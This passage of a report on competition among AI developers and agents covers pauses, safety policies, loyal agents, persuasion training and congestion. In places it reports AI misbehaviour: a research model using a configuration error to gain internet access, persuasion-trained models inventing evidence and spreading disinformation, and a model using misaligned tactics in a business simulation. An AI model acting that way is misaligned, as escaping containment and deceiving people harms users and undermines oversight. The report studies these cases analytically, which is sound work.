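Anthropic has published no figure for the sales it gave up, but any loss was too small to stand out. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which included all nine weeks of the restriction, and the company made an operating profit. Growth was slower in the third quarter, after the wider launch. A company can therefore withhold its best model for two months and still grow very quickly, although this doesn't mean that the restriction helped, because Anthropic was selling other models throughout.

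Anthropic also had time to wait. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. That fits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. It is unknown how long Anthropic would have waited if a rival had been three weeks behind.

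OpenAI stopped some of its training after the July breach, which Sam Altman said had forced a pause, according to Axios. By 18 August, the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and had put its largest training run on hold. Its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described these steps and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Astra was on sale by 11 September, and demand was high enough to fill OpenAI's computers.

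Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI has since said the pause set it back competitively, but does not quantify the setback. If the pause stopped all progress, it would have used up about an eighth of a three-month lead.

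The permanent safeguards may slow development more than either pause. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every piece of text a model produces during its most sensitive training and adds about 20% to the computing required. A fixed supply of chips can then do about 17% less of that training, equivalent to losing two months of it every year. Competitors that don't monitor their models this way don't lose this training time.

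These cases are weak evidence about restraint that benefits only outsiders. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure that also threatened the company's own systems and reputation. The Mythos restriction let Anthropic's partners repair their software, and it also advertised the model's capabilities. All of these measures ended within weeks. They show that competition leaves room for short pauses, but a pause of six months or more remains untested.

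### Can safety win customers?

Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well and its rivals have to copy its precautions to keep up. The best evidence is the spread of written safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and finds that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's early action therefore changed other companies' written policies and eventually what the law required of some of them.

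Companies can copy a policy document more easily than a burdensome precaution, though. Anthropic's promise to pause, the part of its policy that would have set the company back the most, did not last. The spread of these policies also doesn't show that customers wanted them, since governments, employees and the companies' own researchers may have mattered more.

It is also hard to tell from sales figures whether customers reward caution. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company, and its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but customers may have valued its caution or just wanted capable models. Within two months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve, which is some evidence that customers don't reward caution. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman saying that a shift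 towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers.

Competition for customers also encourages some kinds of safety more than others. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate serious AI failures. Airline passengers are on board when a plane crashes, so they have strong reason to choose a careful airline. Business customers have a similar reason to choose an AI system that keeps their data private and makes few mistakes, but much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. Like the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example, those strangers benefit little from competition for customers. It can also harm bystanders, since customers may prefer an agent that puts the customer's interests first.

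### The case for staying at the frontier

A company that accepts all this can still argue that it should keep up. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to be among those building it. They can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical and warn governments with evidence. Anthropic relies on this argument in its policy, which states that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

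The Mythos disclosure is a good example in favour of this argument. Anthropic found a serious danger before the public had access to the model, gave defenders time to prepare and got the government's attention, but it did so by building the dangerous model. The argument works only if the warning and the research do more good than the extra competition does harm, and that harm is hard to see because nobody knows how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

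Every company can also make a case for staying in the race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, each has a reason to continue, though at most one of them can be the most careful. Some may be right to continue, but a government or a rival can't tell which from the argument alone.

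The argument also has no natural stopping point, because a company can say that others would be worse whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 30%. A company could make the argument more convincing by naming in advance the level of danger at which it would stop even if its rivals carried on. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to such a promise. The current policy calls for the company to explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and leaves the final decision to the company's own executives and directors and the trust.

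## Why agents that serve their own users can leave everyone worse off

Competition for customers affects whose interests an AI agent serves, as well as how carefully developers test it. Customers pay for an agent that gets things done for them. An agent can do that perfectly and still cause problems for other people. Once nearly everyone has one, each user also faces the problems that everyone else's agents cause.

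### Whose goals the agent pursues

In AI research, "alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that this definition doesn't specify which people. They say a system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of the person or organisation operating it, regardless of how it affects others, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

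They illustrate the difference with two invented programmers. Ted writes a program to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and he leaves it running after learning that it also polarises users politically. The system does what Mark wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering could stop Ted's program from discriminating, but it might increase the polarisation Mark's system causes.

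A socially aligned agent can still harm some people. A company whose AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, but most societies accept this if consumers benefit and the company obeys the law. Korinek and Balwit want AI systems to weigh costs and benefits to everyone. They concede that people often disagree about what society should want, so their working definition of a socially aligned system is one that respects the preferences on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. The definition gives an agent no guidance where there is no such agreement.

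### How competition selects for loyalty

Suppose developers sell two kinds of agent. A loyal agent does whatever benefits its user most, within the law. A considerate agent does the same but holds back when the total harm to other people would exceed its user's gain. The loyal agent never gets less for its user and sometimes gets more, so buyers who care mainly about results choose it. The developer of the considerate agent loses sales until it changes its product or leaves the market. This can happen even if no developer wants to harm strangers and no agent malfunctions.

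In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They think it plausible that users will also want agents that negotiate ever more frequently, much as automated traders on stock markets came to compete on speed.

The shared online service from the start of the report shows how an assistant's loyalty to its user can do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 people have assistants that use one booking service, and each person gets 20 points of benefit if every assistant sends only the requests it needs. An assistant can also send extra requests to look for better offers, which gives its user 3 more points but slows the service slightly, taking 0.01 points from each of the 1,000 users. Its own user gains 2.99 points overall, while the other 999 lose a total of 9.99. A loyal assistant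 sends the extra requests because its user benefits, although a considerate one would hold back because of the larger loss to everyone else.

| Users with loyal agents | A user with a considerate agent gets | A user with a loyal agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | – |
| 1 | 19.99 | 22.99 |
| 500 | 15.00 | 18.00 |
| 999 | 10.01 | 13.01 |
| 1,000 | – | 13.00 |

Switching to a loyal agent gains a user 2.99 points no matter how many others have switched, but if everyone switches, each user gets 13 points instead of 20. The choice of agent is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though every agent does what its user wants. No user can fix the slow service alone, because going back to a considerate agent would mean giving up 3 points to make the service 0.01 points better.

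Agents' loyalty to their own users leaves no one worse off when the harm to others is small enough. If each assistant's extra traffic took 0.002 points from every user, the total loss would be 2 points against a gain of 3. Everyone would be better off with the extra requests, and a considerate agent would send them too.

Something like this has already happened with crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training AI models. Willis and colleagues note that crawlers competing to download data from small code-hosting sites sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down.

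### What happens when users copy whoever earns more

Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of selection. They asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. They prompted for either a "collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a "selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described each strategy in ordinary language, then turned the description into a short program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs take little computing power to run, so simulating large groups was practical.

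Each game lasted 20 rounds, and in every round each player either cooperated or defected:

- **Public goods:** This is the game described earlier, with a pot that doubles.
- **Collective risk:** Everyone gets 2 points in a round if at least half the group contributes. Anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra point.
- **Common pool resource:** Players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. If all harvest lightly, the stock recovers fully and each player gets 2 points a round, or 40 over the game. If all harvest heavily, each gets 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards.

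Willis and colleagues scored each group's total payoff from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best), a measure they call welfare efficiency. They first tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in which every strategy came from the same model, and varied the share of selfish strategies.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Welfare drops sharply when only about 40% of the group is collective | High welfare if about 40% are collective | High welfare in fully collective groups of every size |
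| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Good welfare even if all are selfish | High welfare if about 50% are collective | Good welfare in any group of 4, but only 50% in a fully collective group of 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Same sharp drop as Claude, to almost 0% in mostly selfish groups | High welfare if about 45% are collective | High welfare in fully collective groups of every size |

Larger groups of mostly selfish agents did worse in the collective risk game, whichever model wrote the strategies, and in the common pool game when Claude or GPT wrote them. The same instruction also produced different strategies from different models. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round of the public goods game, which allowed cooperation to get started. Its collective strategies were the least cooperative of the three. The damage from "selfish" agents therefore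 depends partly on how their developer's model interprets selfishness.

In the second test, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude. They played four games in random groups, and then each compared results with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was

1 / (1 + e^(−(other user's payoff − own payoff))),

with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the other user had earned a tenth of the scale more, the chance of copying was 52%. If the other had earned a tenth less, it was still 48%. Users were therefore only slightly biased towards success, but they repeated the process 2,000 times. The table gives averages over the last 100 repetitions in 100 separate runs.

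| Game | Group size | Users with collective agents | Welfare efficiency | Most common agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Selfish Gemini (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | Selfish GPT (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | Selfish GPT (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | Selfish GPT (80%) |
| Common pool resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Collective Gemini (43%) |
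| Common pool resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Selfish Claude (38%) |

In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% score in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would get under the scoring formula if nobody ever contributed, because then no contributions would be wasted.

The GPT strategies that spread most widely in the large public goods groups were also those that did worst in groups of mostly selfish agents. Users copied these strategies because they earned more than the other agents in the same group, and kept copying them as average earnings fell.

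Large public goods groups drift towards selfishness partly because each contribution returns less to its giver as the group grows. Each agent also has less influence over the others. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others cooperated in the previous round. A collective agent makes up a quarter of a group of four, so it can often keep cooperation going and share in the benefits. In a group of 64, it rarely changes what the others do.

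Willis and colleagues emphasise how the groups form. If half the users have collective agents, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them. Those users do well, and others copy them. A group of 64 has practically no chance of being entirely collective. But lucky draws can't be the whole explanation, because the results barely changed when Willis and colleagues had each user play 16 games before copying instead of four, which averages out much of the luck.

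The results in large groups also held when users were more or less eager to copy success. With stronger copying, the share of users with collective agents fell to between 3% and 6% in groups of 64. With weaker copying, the share was between 23% and 36%, but welfare was still only 19% to 26%.

In one encouraging exception, small groups playing the common pool game with strong copying reached 94% welfare, even though only 12% of users ended up with collective agents. Most users had settled on Gemini's selfish strategies, which conserve the stock in groups of four. A selfish agent can have good reason to protect a resource when its own user would bear much of the damage.

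The simulated users care only about payoffs, have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. Their agents cannot communicate. Real users are also unlikely to ask for an "opportunistic" assistant, and Willis and colleagues did not test the models with prompts that mention no attitude. They present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

### Models trained to win an audience

An agent that sells or campaigns can also harm the people it is trying to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred.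 In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

Text feedback usually produced the larger gains. Against its own untrained version, where 50% would be a tie, Qwen won 50.5% of contests in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4% on the same three tasks. Another model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 messages per task for harmful content.

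| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

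Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing mentioned no material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The figures in El and Zou's summary make the trade-off look sharper than it is. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above a tie in simulated contests, while the harm figures are relative increases from low starting points. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation, for example, amounts to about 13 bad pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. The first two pairs also combine results from different training methods or models. The version of Llama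 that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the 14.0% comes from the other training method.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. On average, populist rhetoric still rose by 19% and misrepresentation in sales by 18%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. The gains in persuasion depended less on the audience. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result, though the test did not establish whether the false claims persuaded them.

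A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Two small Qwen models each played the prosecutor, and another model played a juror whose belief in conviction started at 10%. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that belief, and gave it a fixed list of evidence, which let them identify invented claims. Training raised the juror's final belief from 59% to 96% for the smaller model and from 47% to 96% for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

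This result supports the direction of El and Zou's finding but doesn't replicate it, because the prosecutor had no rival. Each model in *Moloch's Bargain* also competed only against its own drafts during training. Both experiments show what can happen when training rewards persuasion without rewarding honesty. Competition plays its part before training, when it gives companies a reason to train their models that way.

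Some of this deception is also a failure of direct alignment, because a seller who sincerely asks for truthful pitches and gets false ones has not got what it wanted. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse during training at recognising claims they had made up, so asking a model to check its work may not help.

Honest persuasion can also work, since logical appeals were among the methods associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between honesty and persuasiveness by telling the model which methods were acceptable, showing it a few honest examples and penalising dishonest methods. A company can therefore reduce the deception if it chooses to, but Wei and colleagues found the trade-off hard to manage.

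### What developers' rules protect

Developers already limit agents' loyalty to their users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, the people it acts for, from third parties, whose interests should still count. Ethical behaviour generally takes priority over helpfulness, so Claude should not, for instance, help a user make defamatory claims about real people or assist someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. The chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

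OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In one version, OpenAI (2025) lists the risk that an assistant might spread inaccurate and damaging information about a person, and recommends limiting the side effects of the assistant's actions. Other parts of the Model Spec strengthen loyalty to the user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company intends its models' responses to benefit the user rather than increase OpenAI's revenue, which protects users from the developer but doesn't protect outsiders.

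A developer can keep rules against clearly wronging one person and stay competitive, because such wrongs tend to hurt the developer too. The victim can complain, sue or talk to a journalist. Askell and Carlsmith note that harmful help could damage Anthropic's reputation. They also describe Claude as in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could weaken trust in all the others. A developer that dropped these rules to please a few customers might lose many more.

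Small harms spread over many people are much harder to cover. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about assistants that are preachy or needlessly unhelpful. A good response would give neither reporter a story. If an agent invents a report that a rival seller's product caught fire, the first reporter has a story. If a booking assistant sends extra requests that leave 999 strangers each 0.01 points worse off, the first reporter has nothing to write about, even though the total harm is more than three times the user's gain. If the assistant refuses to send them, the second reporter might have a story.

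The constitution's general aim of benefiting society could cover such cases. But to act on it, the assistant would have to know how busy the service is, how many other assistants are doing the same, and whether holding back would achieve anything if the others carried on. Askell and Carlsmith also warn Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and against quietly doing a weaker version of a task. Those instructions are sensible for a single conversation, where a few extra requests do almost no harm.

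There may also be no agreed norm for the assistant to follow. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching people took a great deal of labour, governments watched only important suspects, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI removed that protection by reducing the labour needed. Similarly, people once sent a booking service few requests because each one took time, so nobody needed a rule limiting them.

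Some cases fall in between. Calling the watch case silicone is a false statement to a particular buyer, which a rule about honesty clearly covers. Another trained model wrote that the case was made from "high-quality materials", which El and Zou consider potentially misleading but not demonstrably false. No single buyer loses much from a vague boast, but shoppers in general may learn to distrust product descriptions.

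Developers also choose which uses to restrict. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on their election task, the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Wei and colleagues cite Vending-Bench 2, a test in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated business and used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. Each supplier was a single, identifiable party, the kind of outsider that such rules should protect best.

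### Buyers who care and developers with many customers

Most people are not purely selfish, as Korinek and Balwit point out, and consumers can refuse to buy from AI companies whose products harm others. In the booking example, a buyer who gave a stranger's loss at least 30% of the weight of their own would prefer the considerate agent. Many people might meet that standard if they could see the harm, but they would see only a service that is slightly slower for everyone, with nothing to connect the delay to their own assistant.

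Buyers would also have to trust that an agent sold as considerate really holds back. Willis and colleagues assume that people usually can't see the strategy their assistant follows. A developer could advertise restraint without delivering it, and its customers would get slightly better results than it had promised.

Even sincere buyers of considerate agents need enough others to join them, like the members of a partial pact in the public goods game. They break even when 300 of the 1,000 users choose considerate agents. Those 300 then get 13 points each, the same as if nobody held back, while the other 700 get 16 each. Companies that buy agents may be harder to recruit than individuals. Korinek and Balwit argue that informal norms work best in communities of people and influence organisations only through the people who work there.

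A large developer, unlike any single buyer, can make all its agents hold back at once. If it supplies 600 of the 1,000 assistants, each of its customers gives up 3 points but gains 6 from the lighter traffic. This restraint makes its customers better off whenever the developer has more than 30% of the market. But each customer could gain another 2.99 points by moving to a rival's loyal agent, so the restraint lasts only if customers find switching troublesome or don't notice the difference.

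If a limit applied to every agent, users would have no reason to switch agents to avoid it. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly, as well as on the people and companies that operate them, and that some of these norms may be easier to enforce on software than on people. For example, it was hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased, but a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias.

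## Crowding and contests among people who use AI

In the booking example, the harm comes from the number of requests. Users can also get in one another's way when each agent makes only one request. Agents that run on similar models may all choose the same road or the same hour. When only one applicant can get a job, a better letter for one lowers the others' chances.

### Fifty agents on two roads

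In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and was given a record of its last five trips and a daily announcement. The table gives the median result of ten runs.

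| Daily announcement | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without an announcement, nearly all the agents on the slower road left it at once, so the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. The tip alone split the agents almost evenly. When the researchers added the warning, about 96% of the agents ended up on the road that wasn't recommended, often explaining that others would switch to the recommended one.

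If 47 agents take one road and three take the other, a trip on the crowded road lasts 95 minutes. Any one of the 47 could switch and arrive in 26 minutes. Each is therefore failing its own user, so the jam is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an equilibrium. The jam still persisted to the end when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting jammed one road even when they saw only the tip. Every agent was also instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

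People did much better. In twelve groups of 20, their trips averaged 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning. Some people tended to take the recommended road and others to avoid it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. Ezaki and colleagues then recruited another 240 people for groups that also contained agents, all of whom saw the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip for people | Average trip for agents | Group average |
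|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

People increasingly took the road that the AI agents avoided. They knew that some players were AI but were poor at guessing how many, so they were probably responding to their own travel times. With 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. The people also made the agents' trips shorter than they would have been in a group of agents alone.

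A real user whose agent did this badly would have good reason to drive without it or buy another. That gives developers a commercial motive to fix the problem, a motive they lack when an agent's extra requests slow a service for strangers. But a developer can't fix it by giving every customer the same better answer, because an empty road would fill up if all 50 agents took it.

### Random advice, queues and prices

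A navigation service could avoid the jam by choosing a road for each user at random. If 50 drivers each followed a separate coin flip, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes, shorter than under any of the four announcements. Users would have little reason to ignore the advice, since a driver who switched roads when traffic was evenly split would arrive almost two minutes later. Varying the announcement among users also helps. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all of them saw travel times, 95 when all saw the tip and warning, and 65 when five saw the warning and the rest saw travel times.

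Keeping people involved, rather than letting AI agents act alone, may also preserve some variety, because people sometimes change what the AI suggests. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining with AI help, people who asked an AI adviser for an offer changed its suggestion 29% of the time.

Spreading people out works only if there is enough room for them. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulated seven agents that each decided whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. When there was room for more than about 60% of them, agents that ran on different models and learned from experience almost never overloaded the resource. When there was room for fewer than half, these agents overloaded it more often than simple agents that chose at random.

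The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and separate code handled the learning. The random agents also had an advantage because Johnson set their chance of trying to use the resource to the share of agents it could hold, a figure the other agents didn't know. The result is therefore better evidence for matching random choices to capacity than for using less intelligent agents.

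Random choices can overload a shared resource even when average demand matches its capacity. If seven cars share two charging points and each independently tries to charge with probability 2/7, more than two will turn up about 32% of the time. A booking queue would prevent this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests priority queues or caps on each user's share if agents for well-resourced users keep taking the scarce slots.

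Unlike a cap, a fee can block extra requests only when their harm exceeds their value to the user. In the booking example, the extra requests are worth 3 points to the user and cause 9.99 points of harm, so a fee equal to the harm would stop them. If the harm were only 2 points, a fee of 2 would let them through, but a cap would still block them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes a "pay-per-crawl" feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, that already lets some site owners charge AI agents for visits. But an owner has to estimate the harm, and a fee matters less to richer users.

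### Contests for a fixed prize

Random advice is little help to people competing for something that only one of them can have. Suppose ten equally good applicants want a job worth $1,000 to whoever gets it. Each has a 10% chance, worth $100. An AI writing tool costs $20 and makes an application count twice as much with the employer. An applicant's chance is then

weight of own application / total weight of all ten,

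where an application has a weight of 2 with AI and 1 without.

| Applicants using AI | An applicant with AI expects | An applicant without AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100 |
| 1 | $162 | $91 |
| 5 | $113 | $67 |
| 9 | $85 | $53 |
| 10 | $80 | – |

The first applicant to use the tool gains $62, while the other nine lose about $82 between them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because using the tool is a dominant strategy, yet once all ten use it, each is back to a 10% chance and has spent $20.

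This loss depends on what the tool costs and how much time it saves. If it also saved each applicant $30 worth of writing time, all ten would be better off using it, even though the improved letters gave none of them an advantage. The employer could still be worse off if the letters had previously helped it choose among applicants.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to such letters on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model scored how closely letters fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18.

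| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average score for fit | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as one extra point | $9 | $3 |
| Success rate per application, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |

The scores and price cuts in the second column are for jobs posted after late March 2024. The price cuts are calculated from Galdin and Silbert's estimates of how employers chose among applicants. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs as before, so each application's chance of success more than halved.

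A cover letter can show a worker's ability if writing a good one takes effort and is easier for more able workers, which economists call a costly signal. Before ChatGPT was released, workers who spent longer on an application wrote letters that fit the job better, and workers with better letters were more likely to complete the job successfully. After its release, letter quality no longer predicted success. Among letters written with the job website's own AI tool, those that took longer fit the job less well.

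This is a comparison over time on one website, and other things also changed. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Workers overall lost about 4% of their gains from the market, even counting the time they saved on writing. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

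The real market therefore differs from the contest among ten equal applicants, in which everyone loses. When letters stop revealing ability, weaker workers can gain while stronger ones lose. The simulation also overstates the change up to 2024, because employers still gave letters some weight.

### Making applications informative again

Freelancer.com's employers can't see who used its AI tool, so a ban on AI-written letters would be hard to enforce. Shahidi and colleagues instead expect websites to make posting harder again, for example by charging for each post or limiting how many a person can send. They add that such rules need identity checks, because someone with several accounts can avoid a limit.

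A fee would reduce the number of applications but wouldn't replace the lost signal. It costs able and less able workers the same, so paying it shows that a worker is keen or can afford it, not that the worker is good. A limit on applications has the same weakness, though it doesn't favour people with more money. To judge ability, an employer needs a task that good workers find easier, such as a short, paid test under supervision. Such tests take up the employer's time, so they make most sense after a fee or limit has reduced the number of applicants.

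AI could also reduce the need to apply everywhere. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could learn what workers and employers want and rank thousands of options for them. A matching program could then use both sides' rankings to pair them. People rarely rank so many options by hand because it takes too long.

### Products people would pay to see gone

When all ten applicants use the writing tool, one who gave it up alone would lose about $27, but each would pay up to $20 for all ten to give it up. Researchers who asked applicants only how much they would need to be paid to stop using the tool would learn that applicants value it, but not that they would prefer it not to exist.

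In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. They offered more than 1,000 US college students deals, some for real money, to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The table shows average answers from people who used each platform.

| Who switches off | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
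| The student, when others on campus are also asked to | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer it not to exist. Many students said they kept using the platforms for fear of missing out. People who didn't use TikTok would pay even more than its users to have it switched off for everyone, which suggests that its popularity harms them too.

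Some of the evidence is weaker. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, and the average of $6 is small. For TikTok the figure was 60%, but only 33% of its users said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. College students may also differ from other users.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement for an AI product. In its two main experiments, 1,992 parents of teenagers said what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Parents offered $1.83 more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers in their state or region who used AI. Their offers were more than 60% higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

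In the first experiment, the researchers also told roughly half of the parents about a study in which students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse on a later maths test without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, but they offered almost as much for the subscription as the other parents. They also became more likely to want AI banned for all students (57% were in favour, compared with 44% of the other parents).

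Two further experiments found little evidence that parents offered more because they took other families' choices as a sign of quality. Parents who heard that more teenagers used AI didn't rate it more highly or become less keen on a ban. But parents answered only a yes-or-no question about a ban, and the study didn't measure what they would pay for one, so it shows pressure to keep up and support for a collective limit but not the full trap. The risk information also had a somewhat larger effect on offers in the second experiment, which didn't mention AI's short-term benefits.

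For AI chatbots in general, researchers have measured the equivalent of the first row of the social media table. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that US adults would have needed an average of $124.50 to give up these tools for a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of people with very high values pulled up the average. These figures don't measure how much of the value comes from keeping up with other users. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them to stop as well.

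Telling people about a product's risks won't get them to give it up if each would still lose out by quitting alone. A school, though, can change the rules for a whole class at once. It doesn't have to ban AI, since Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI tutors designed to guide students through problems can help them without doing much harm later. For social media, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues favour restricting the design features that make people afraid of being left out.

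### Can agents bargain the problem away?

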